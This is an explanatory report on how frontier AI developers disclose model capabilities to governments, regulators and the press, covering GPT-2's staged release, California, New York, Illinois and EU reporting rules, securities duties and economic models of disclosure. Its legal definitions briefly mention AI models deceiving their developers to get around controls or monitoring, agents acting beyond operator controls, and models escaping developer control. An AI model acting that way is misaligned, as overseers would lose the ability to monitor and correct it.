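# How AI developers disclose frontier capabilities to governments and the press

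## What developers disclose, to whom, and by which channels

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Before releasing a model, they test how well it writes software, whether it can break into a computer network, and how much it could help someone make a pathogen. Governments, journalists and the public learn about these capabilities mostly from the developer, which may brief officials in private, let a government laboratory test the model, file a legally required report, publish a document, or talk to a reporter.

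Governments have an interest in learning about frontier capabilities early, but often they have not. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the EU's AI Act, whose early drafts did not address general-purpose models. The paper, some of whose authors worked at Google DeepMind, says reporting should make people aware of risks, push developers towards safer practice, and give policymakers enough information to respond in time.

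### Why the developer knows first

Training a large model takes weeks or months, and the developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, along the way. Staff test the checkpoints to see whether training is going well, so they can see the first sign of a new ability before the model is complete. They run more tests on the finished model, and employees may then start to write code or run experiments with it while outsiders still have no access. A model is internally deployed when the developer uses it for its own work, whether or not outsiders can use it.

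Some useful information exists before training begins, because developers have to plan and budget for computing power in advance, and the amount is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (2023), Mulani and Whittlestone built on this by recommending that developers give the British government a "training run report" in increasingly complete versions, ideally at least a month before training, then during it, and again at least a month before release. They also expected the lag between developing a capability and announcing it to grow, because developers were adding safety checks before release, and only the developer knows about the capability while those checks run.

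Things can also go wrong during that interval. In October 2026, three US agencies published ten practices for handling incidents that arise while developers train or evaluate AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* in the National Law Review, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach the operator's controls. Such guidance is useful because a model can matter to outsiders before its release.

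### Claim, evidence and access

A developer can make a capability claim, provide evidence for it, or give access to the model. A capability claim is a statement that a model can or cannot do something. Evidence is whatever lets others judge the claim, such as test results, the method behind them, or logs. Access lets them use the model themselves. For example, with its text-generating model GPT-2, OpenAI provided claims, evidence, and access at different times and to different people in 2019.

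On 14 February 2019, OpenAI claimed in *Better language models and their implications* that GPT-2 could generate text of "unprecedented quality" and said it would not release the trained model for fear of malicious use. As evidence, it offered a technical paper, some samples that it admitted to choosing by hand, and a table of scores. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to, GPT-2 scored 70.7%, against a previous record of 63.7% and a human score above 92%. OpenAI released only a much smaller version of the model.

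Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote the next day that academic specialists in language processing had responded mostly negatively. They held that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media attention. Outsiders had no good way to settle the matter, because neither the samples nor the scores measured how much harm the full model could do.

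OpenAI shared the two largest versions of GPT-2 with partners in May and reported the partners' findings in November. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda for four different ideologies, which supported the original worry. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), scored 6.91 out of 10, the next size down scored 6.72, and a medium version scored 6.07. These scores suggested that the last increase in size added little to that worry, and OpenAI cited the small gain in credibility as a reason to release the full model.

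OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse up to that point. But it had already released smaller versions and conceded that it could not know of every threat, so the lack of evidence does not show whether its caution was necessary or effective.

A developer that hands over a model risks a leak, which it cannot reverse the way it can correct a mistaken report. In 2022 Stability AI let users run its image generator Stable Diffusion on the company's servers, and planned to release the weights, the file of parameters needed to run a copy, later. Someone leaked the weights after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

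A government with access to a model still needs a written report from its developer, and Mulani and Whittlestone gave three reasons. The report is likely to include results from tests that the government lacks the expertise or capacity to run. It contains facts that nobody can learn by using the model. And the developer can send it before the model is finished. Without access, though, the reader of a report has to trust the developer. Kolt and colleagues listed inadvertent and deliberate misreporting among the obstacles to any reporting scheme, and proposed legal sanctions and independent auditors to address it.

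Both tests and trials depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they needed a few tries to get a good sample from GPT-2. On subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable, but on highly technical subjects it could do badly. Someone who tried once, on an obscure subject, would have honestly described a much weaker model than the one in OpenAI's samples. One clear success is enough to show that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough, so a claim that a model lacks an ability is harder to support than a claim that it has one.

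Elicitation matters most near a threshold, the level at which a new duty or safeguard takes effect. Some thresholds are based on the number of computing operations used in training, which the developer can calculate in advance. Others are based on capability, and a weak test can place a model below a threshold that a stronger test would show it had reached. Developers usually explain where a model stands in its system card, a document published with the model that reports its capabilities, tests and safeguards. The system card developed from the shorter model card, such as the one OpenAI published with the full version of GPT-2.

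### The channels

Six channels carry most of what developers tell governments and the press.

| Channel | Who receives it | What it mostly carries | Can the recipient check it? | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | Officials, lawmakers, sometimes journalists | Claims, with some evidence | Rarely, unless the developer adds test data or access | No, unless someone later gives an account of it |
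| Pre-deployment testing | Government testing bodies and other outside evaluators | Access | Yes, within the limits of time, access and elicitation | Only if the tester or the developer publishes results |
| Statutory filing | The authority that the law names | Claims and evidence of the kinds the law lists | In part: the authority can ask questions, but may have no model to test | Mostly not, though some laws also require publication |
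| Published report, such as a system card | Anyone | Claims and evidence | In part: outsiders can repeat some tests on the released model | Yes |
| Press contact | Journalists | Claims, occasionally early access | Rarely before publication, except through other sources | Yes, once the story runs |
| Incident report | A designated authority, sometimes the people affected | An account of an event | Sometimes, where a victim or investigator holds separate records | It varies; some developers publish their own account |

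The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes between briefings and incident reports, which people often conflate. A briefing on a new capability is voluntary, can happen at any time, and works best as an exchange. A defined event triggers an incident report, which goes one way, to an authority, usually because a law or an agreement requires it. The Forum warned against linking the two, because a company will mention less in a briefing if anything it says could trigger a formal reporting duty.

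That is plausible, but the Forum is an industry body, and its members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are the companies that would have to do the reporting. The disagreement is sharpest over near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The Forum thought voluntary channels were generally better suited to them. Kolt and colleagues said developers should report near misses to governments, along with deaths, serious injuries and damage to infrastructure. They too would accept a voluntary scheme at first, but they wanted governments to receive the information routinely.

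Developers also share information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats against them, and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or offensive hacking. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share any of this with governments, so a rival company may learn of a dangerous capability through a channel that officials cannot see.

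A finding disclosed to government can also reach the public without its supporting evidence. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies confirmed that American developers had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, as The Paypers reported in *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and saw no immediate and widespread threat. They did not name the systems affected, and the public could not check their claim.

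### The bodies that receive disclosures

Kolt and colleagues said that a government recipient should be able to keep secrets, understand what it reads, have the resources and legal authority to respond, and be independent enough to do so impartially. The bodies that developers now deal with meet these conditions very unevenly.

In the United States the main point of contact is CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as TechRadar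 explained in *'Yes, we will make that change'*, and by November the centre, previously called CAISI, had changed its name.

The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that CAISI was allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought the closer tie could bring it more prominence and money.

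The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tests frontier models for the UK government and relies on developers' cooperation for access to them.

Two other American bodies have national security roles. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence and cyber agency, decides which models count as covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). These are models that a classified benchmark shows to have advanced cyber capabilities. Before deciding, the NSA's director must consult the head of the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy from the White House. CAISI could in principle publish an unclassified evaluation in full, but outsiders cannot expect the same of a classified one, however good the testing.

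The remaining two have a legal mandate to receive disclosures. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. California's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes, receives reports of serious AI safety incidents under a 2025 state law.

### From voluntary promises to review before release

In 2019 OpenAI decided by itself what to disclose about GPT-2 and when. It called its approach an experiment and urged governments to monitor such systems' capabilities more systematically. Governments began to ask for more in 2023. Three leading developers promised the UK "early access" to their models, though Mulani and Whittlestone noted that nobody had yet worked out how this would operate. In July seven companies made a broader set of promises in Washington, which the White House announced as *Voluntary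 Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, listed eight commitments, including security testing before release, sharing information about risks, and reporting publicly on what AI systems can and cannot do. EPIC also pointed out that the announcement included no way to enforce them.

A legal duty to disclose followed in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI. According to Kolt and colleagues, the order required developers to tell the federal government about their training activities, who owned and held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model or try to make it misbehave. The duty initially covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequence data. The order did not specify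 what the reports had to contain. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a study of how to regulate frontier AI, argued that regulators could fill this gap because the information governments need is fairly clear and model cards were already common practice. It expected the American regulators to be quite specific.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, in his first week back in office, before it could show much. In June his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and told developers that its standards would no longer limit them. Investing News Network reported both steps in *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. CAISI kept the power to make voluntary agreements and run evaluations, so the testing channel stayed open after the federal duty to report ended.

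The European Union and California introduced binding disclosure duties. The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's governor signed the state's frontier AI law the following month. A developer in San Francisco could now be required to report to a state emergency agency and the European Commission, while it dealt with the US federal government by agreement.

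Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. When he wrote in mid-October, the administration had not published the governing framework, and outsiders could not tell which models were covered.

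## What the law requires developers to report

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union each require frontier developers to report on their models. Under all four sets of rules, the main duties apply when a developer releases a model or an incident does harm. None requires a developer to report a dangerous capability just because it has discovered one, so a developer that finds one in an unreleased model may not have to tell anyone immediately.

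The California Legislature acted first with *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law adopted key elements of a state expert group's report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's lawmakers passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and rewrote it before it took effect. The new text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's definitions word for word. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*.

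Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It goes further than the other two laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55(1) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act states these obligations in general terms. A voluntary Code of Practice gives the detail, mainly in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Regulators treat a developer that follows the Code as complying with the Act. A developer that does not sign the Code has the same legal obligations and must show in some other way that it meets them.

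### Who must report, what and when

The three states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the laws' duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in these states, wherever the company is based. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but the firm cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

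The states also share a definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
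- by evading the control of its developer or user.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 for new models, from August 2027 for older ones |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
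| What triggers a report | Release; a critical safety incident; an assessment of risk from internal use | As in California, plus developing or operating a frontier model in the state | As in New York, plus the yearly audit | Reaching the computing threshold; placing a model on the market; a serious incident; a request from the AI Office |
| What it must contain | Release: summaries of risk assessments, their results and outsiders' part in them. Incident: date, why it qualifies, short description | As in California, plus a statement of owners and contacts | As in New York; release summaries must be machine-readable | Release: how the developer identified, analysed and mitigated systemic risks. Incident: timeline, harm, chain of events, root cause, corrective action |
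| Who receives it | The public; the Office of Emergency Services | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; the state emergency management agency; for incidents and audits, also the Attorney General | The AI Office; the public sometimes gets a summary |
| Deadline | Release: by the day of release. Incident: 15 days. Internal use: every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Incident: 72 hours. Internal use: as in California, but the office must agree to another schedule. Otherwise as in California | As in New York; audit report public within 30 days of receipt | Computing notice: two weeks. Model report: before the model goes on the market. Incident: 2 to 15 days |
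| What stays confidential | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, redacted passages | As in California | As in California, plus the full audit report | Information sent to the AI Office, under Article 78 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing owner statement | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

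All three states also require a developer to disclose within 24 hours any critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must report it to an authority appropriate to the incident, such as the police.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is ten times lower than the American one and may soon cover far more companies than its drafters wanted. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to update it.

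### What a developer must publish

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish two kinds of document. The first is a framework that explains how the company sets capability thresholds, tests models against them, applies safeguards and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The act lets each developer set its own thresholds, but a large developer that breaks its own framework violates the act and is subject to a civil penalty. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

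The second document is a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must give only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in a system card. The act does not prescribe specific tests or set a standard for elicitation, so two developers could both comply while publishing evidence of very different quality.

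Developers may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can therefore usually see that something is missing but cannot check whether the reason was good.

From 2028, Illinois will let an outside auditor check whether developers comply with part of its act. The Illinois General Assembly's text gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, and bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other. The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks, release reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The auditor need not check whether the company reported every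 incident, because incident reporting is in a different section. The audit report that the state receives is also redacted.

The three acts also prohibit any frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. The ban does not depend on a model's release, so it would apply to claims about a model still in internal use. It does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

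Under EU rules, developers send most of the information they disclose to the regulator. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories to the Code must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that developers should publish high-level summaries when needed to reduce risks, except for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". Under the Code's transparency chapter, in the European Commission's *AI Act Documents*, developers give the AI Office other technical documentation only when it asks.

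The EU framework, unlike the American laws, requires a signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. It must do this for each systemic risk that it has divided into tiers. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the signatory has to justify it and state its assumptions. If developers make these estimates carefully, the AI Office will have advance notice of some capabilities.

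### What counts as an incident

A "critical safety incident" is one of four things in all three states:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

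These definitions are narrow. A developer would not have to report the theft of a highly dangerous model's weights until somebody was hurt. Nor would it have to report an agent's break-in to another company's computers solely because the break-in caused a few million dollars in damage. Only the fourth definition covers a warning sign without requiring an injury, and it excludes deception found in tests designed to detect it, where a careful developer would hope to find it.

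The reporting period also starts at different points in different states. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait until its investigation is complete. The first report can be brief, and the developer may amend it later.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) sets out the schedule for incident reports under the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The two-day limit applies when a model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and the five-day limit applies to a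 serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories must also look for incidents in press reports, research papers and incident databases. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that these duties apply throughout a model's life, including before release.

### One model, from January to May

Suppose a developer has revenue above $500 million, operates in all three states, sells in the EU and has signed the Code. It has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its staff start using the model on 11 January 2027. On 17 February, a test shows that the model can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon. The company adds safeguards and releases the model on 18 May.

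| Date | Event | What the developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| Before January | Training is set to pass 10²⁵ operations | EU: notice to the Commission within two weeks of knowing this; within four weeks of that notice, a confirmed framework, which the developer must also notify to the AI Office |
| From 1 January | New York's and Illinois's acts take effect | New York and Illinois: a statement of owners, addresses and contacts |
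| 11 January | Internal use begins | Nothing |
| 17 February | The test finds the dangerous capability | Nothing that day |
| 31 March | The first quarter ends | All three states: a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| 18 May | Release | EU: model report to the AI Office before this. All three states: public transparency report by this date |

The February finding is not a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived its developer. However, the developer might have to tell the AI Office something before May. The Code requires it to keep its framework up to date, including its estimates of when its models will reach a higher risk tier. If the February result shows that the model reached a tier earlier than forecast, the estimate is out of date. The Code requires updates "as appropriate", which leaves the developer considerable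 discretion over the timing.

State officials may first hear about the result in the quarterly summary on 31 March, six weeks after the test. That summary covers catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use", which would plainly include a finding that the model could break out of the company's network. A model that can help with a biological weapon is dangerous mainly when people outside the company can use it. The developer could therefore argue that its vetted employees pose little such risk and leave the finding out, though a cautious lawyer would probably include it.

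California also lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule by writing to the Office of Emergency Services. If the company chose to report every six months, its next summary would be due on 30 June, after the release. New York and Illinois allow a different schedule only if the state agrees.

The public learns about the February result on 18 May, 90 days after the test, and only in summary. If the developer let a few companies use the model on 20 April, the state reports would be due that day, because the acts define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use. Giving the model to a government laboratory mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so it does not bring the date forward.

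It is not entirely clear how much Illinois requires developers to report in 2027. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, gives 2028 as the start of transparency reporting, but the act applies that date only to the framework and the audit. However, the release report summarises assessments made under the framework, so a developer could argue that it has little to summarise before 2028. This will matter little to a company that already publishes the same material for California.

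Changing the facts shows where the rules stop:

- **The company shelves the model in February.** It makes no release and no further internal use, so no rule has a scheduled report that would carry the finding.
- **Someone steals the weights in March, and nobody is hurt.** None of the three states requires an incident report. In the EU the theft would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, with a report due in five days.
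- **The February test shows that the model can do most of the work of building its successor.** This is not one of the three routes to catastrophic risk, so the state laws reach it only if the developer connects it to one of them, such as loss of control.
- **The company tells a reporter in March that its models cannot help with biological weapons.** Saying nothing would have been lawful. This statement would probably breach California's ban on misleading claims.

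An employee can lawfully report the finding in February. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks who report to the state Attorney General or a federal authority, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. It does not require them to report, and this provision does not protect them if they go to a journalist. New York's act has no comparable section.

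### Confidentiality and enforcement

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests in all three states. New York's exemption for the summaries cites section 1421 of the act, although the duty to send them is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting error, but someone seeking the summaries could argue that the exemption doesn't cover them.

In California, the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office may also share the internal-use summaries. Federal officials could therefore learn from a state about a capability that the developer never disclosed to them.

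California, New York and Illinois will publish yearly reports with anonymised totals of the incidents developers report. California's first is due from 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by January 2029. Until California publishes its figures, outsiders have no official count and cannot tell whether a year with few reported incidents reflects safe models, narrow definitions or companies that failed to report.

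Only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties in California and Illinois. New York's act also gives that role to its Attorney General and rules out private lawsuits. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that qualifies as a large frontier developer, and a far smaller share of the leading developers' revenue. The main penalty clauses apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but none of the three acts sets a fine for those that don't.

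The EU can impose much larger fines. Hill (2025) explains in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the AI Office could not enforce its rules for new models until August 2026, a year after they took effect. That month, the Commission began sending requests for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. Article 101 lets it fine providers that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can send a request without accusing a provider of wrongdoing, and if officials know what to ask, they can obtain information that no scheduled report would contain.

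The chairs of the Code's safety chapter doubted that the AI Office had enough people to do this well. They praised its technical staff but recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people, and said that nobody there was assigned to monitor frontier developments. They also asked for a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, whose legal protection they considered limited.

### What federal law compels

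No federal statute requires developers to tell the US government what a new model can do before they release it. Executive Order 14409 relies on voluntary agreements, and President Trump revoked the earlier reporting duty in 2025.

General laws still apply. A developer that chooses to brief federal officials commits a crime if it knowingly and wilfully lies to them about something material. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims made to customers. Congressional committees can subpoena documents and testimony, and may soon do so more often. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and their oversight plans include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None of these powers produces routine reports, because someone has to suspect a problem before officials use them.

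Federal action could also weaken the state duties. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. A secrecy clause in a federal contract might therefore block a report to California. It is unclear from the act whether a testing agreement with CAISI counts as such a contract.

The states allow a federal replacement for their incident rules. California may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter standards, and a developer that follows it then also complies with the state's incident rules. New York would still require a copy of each incident report. Illinois would accept a federal scheme only if it included equivalent independent audits.

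### What a listed developer owes its investors

Anthropic took on further disclosure duties when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. A company selling shares to the public in the United States files a registration statement, whose main part is the prospectus. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires the prospectus to discuss the material factors that make the investment risky. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to avoid misleading readers.

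After listing, the company must file annual and quarterly reports, and it must report certain events within four business days. These events include material cybersecurity incidents, for which the four days start when the company decides that the incident is material. They do not include the discovery of a new capability.

The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude for the company. A dangerous capability becomes material if it is likely to delay an important product, require costly safeguards, or bring lawsuits or regulation.

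The February finding could pass or fail this test for reasons unrelated to public danger. If it delayed the company's main product by three months, investors would probably need to know. If engineers fixed the problem in two weeks by adding a filter, investors probably would not need to know, even though the model without the filter would be just as dangerous if someone stole it. Some dangerous capabilities even raise a company's value, since customers will pay for a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software.

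Companies do not always have to disclose even a material fact immediately. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that investors cannot sue over pure silence under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, but can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to Alphabet in 2021, finding that a company can mislead investors by warning that a problem might occur when it already has.

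This would matter to the hypothetical developer if, like Anthropic, it had listed its shares in November 2026. If its financial year ended in December, its first annual report would be due by the end of March 2027, about six weeks after the test. A warning that "future models could" help someone make a biological weapon would then be risky, because the company would already have a model that could. It could revise the warning without publishing the test, the score or the method. Securities filings are therefore better evidence that a developer takes a risk seriously than of how capable its model is.

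### Changes under way

New York and California can change their rules without waiting for Congress. New York's new office may consider requiring more information after an incident, and may make developers send it their frameworks directly. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered, which is difficult when the test depends on a computing total that the developer holds.

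The FRONTIER Act has the most specific disclosure provisions of any proposal in Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote it with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill in November 2026. Her new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits concerning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. These requirements would fill the gap in the state laws on models that can build their successors, at least if they begin when a developer uses a model internally.

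In November, a second proposal, the SAFE AI bill, was still an outline released by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

The reworked FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are less strict than the act. New York's 72-hour deadline and Illinois's audits could therefore remain in force if Congress set weaker standards. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him.

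## What a developer gains and loses by saying more

The law often lets a developer keep a dangerous capability secret for weeks or months. Whether it discloses the capability sooner depends on how officials, customers and rivals would react, and on what they would conclude if it said nothing. Economists have modelled this kind of choice since the early 1980s, mostly for companies deciding what to tell investors.

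### When evidence is free and the recipient can check it

In a verifiable disclosure, the recipient can check the information, so the sender can withhold some of it but cannot lie undetected. Audited accounts are verifiable, as are test results that officials can repeat. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that a sender may disclose verifiable information that it would prefer nobody knew.

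Suppose the danger of a model is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the developer knows the number. The developer wants officials to believe the number is low, because they impose restrictions in proportion to the danger they expect. It can prove the number to them or say nothing.

If officials drew no conclusion from silence, they would assume that a silent developer's model had the average danger of 50 out of 100. Every developer below 50 would then do better by disclosing. That would leave only those between 50 and 100 silent, with an average of 75, so developers between 50 and 75 would disclose too. Officials would then assume a danger of 87.5 for those still silent, and more developers would disclose, in a process economists call unravelling.

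If officials assume that a silent developer's model has a danger score of S, every developer with a lower score discloses, and the scores of those who stay silent average (S + 100)/2. That average equals S only when S is 100, so every developer discloses except the one with the most dangerous possible model, for which disclosing makes no difference. The officials' suspicion is enough to cause this, even if the developers are not public-spirited.

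### Why companies stay silent anyway

In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith gives the two standard explanations for why companies withhold information. Either disclosure costs them something, or the audience cannot tell whether they have anything to disclose.

Robert Verrecchia analysed the effect of cost in 1983. Suppose that disclosing costs the developer 10 points, perhaps because the evidence gives away a trade secret. A developer with danger T that discloses is now as badly off as if officials put it at T + 10. At the threshold it is indifferent between speaking and staying silent:

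T + 10 = (T + 100)/2, so T = 80.

Developers that score above 80 stay silent, and officials correctly believe that they average 90. Disclosing puts a burden on a developer equivalent to 10 more points, and lower totals are better for it. A developer at 75 discloses because its total of 85 is better than the 90 officials would assume if it stayed silent, while one at 85 stays silent because disclosing would bring its total to 95. Each extra point of burden lowers the threshold by two points, so nobody discloses when the burden reaches 50.

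The officials are right on average, so their average estimate is 50 whatever developers do. In this example four developers in five disclose, so a developer that has not yet tested its model expects to lose 8 points by disclosing and to gain nothing on average. Smith notes that a company in this position would like to commit to never disclosing, although society might still benefit from the information. A developer could therefore oppose a general reporting rule and still rush to publish its own reassuring results.

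Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it costs nothing. In his theory, investors do not know whether the manager has any information to release. Suppose there is an even chance that an AI developer never tested its model, and that a developer that did not test cannot prove it. An untested model has an average danger of 50, and its developer has to stay silent. A developer that did test can also stay silent, and outsiders cannot tell it apart from one that did not.

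Disclosure is free again, so the developer at the threshold T must be exactly as dangerous as officials take a silent one to be. They average the untested developers with those hiding a number above T:

T = [½ × 50 + ½ × (1 − T/100) × (T + 100)/2] ÷ [½ + ½ × (1 − T/100)]

With t = T/100, this becomes t² − 4t + 2 = 0, so t = 2 − √2 and T is about 58.6. Developers whose tests find a danger above 58.6 stay silent, and officials estimate the danger of a silent developer's model at about 58.6. The hidden results average about 79, so officials underestimate the danger of those models, and they overestimate the danger of untested ones.

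The threshold above which developers stay silent depends heavily on p, the chance that a developer never tested. On this scale, the threshold is 100/(1 + √p). If p is one in ten, developers above 76 stay silent, and if it is one in a hundred, those above 91 do. Officials can therefore learn a lot just by establishing that a test took place. A reporting form that requires a developer to choose between "not tested", "tested, result withheld" and the result itself would remove the ambiguity about whether it tested, as long as it answers truthfully.

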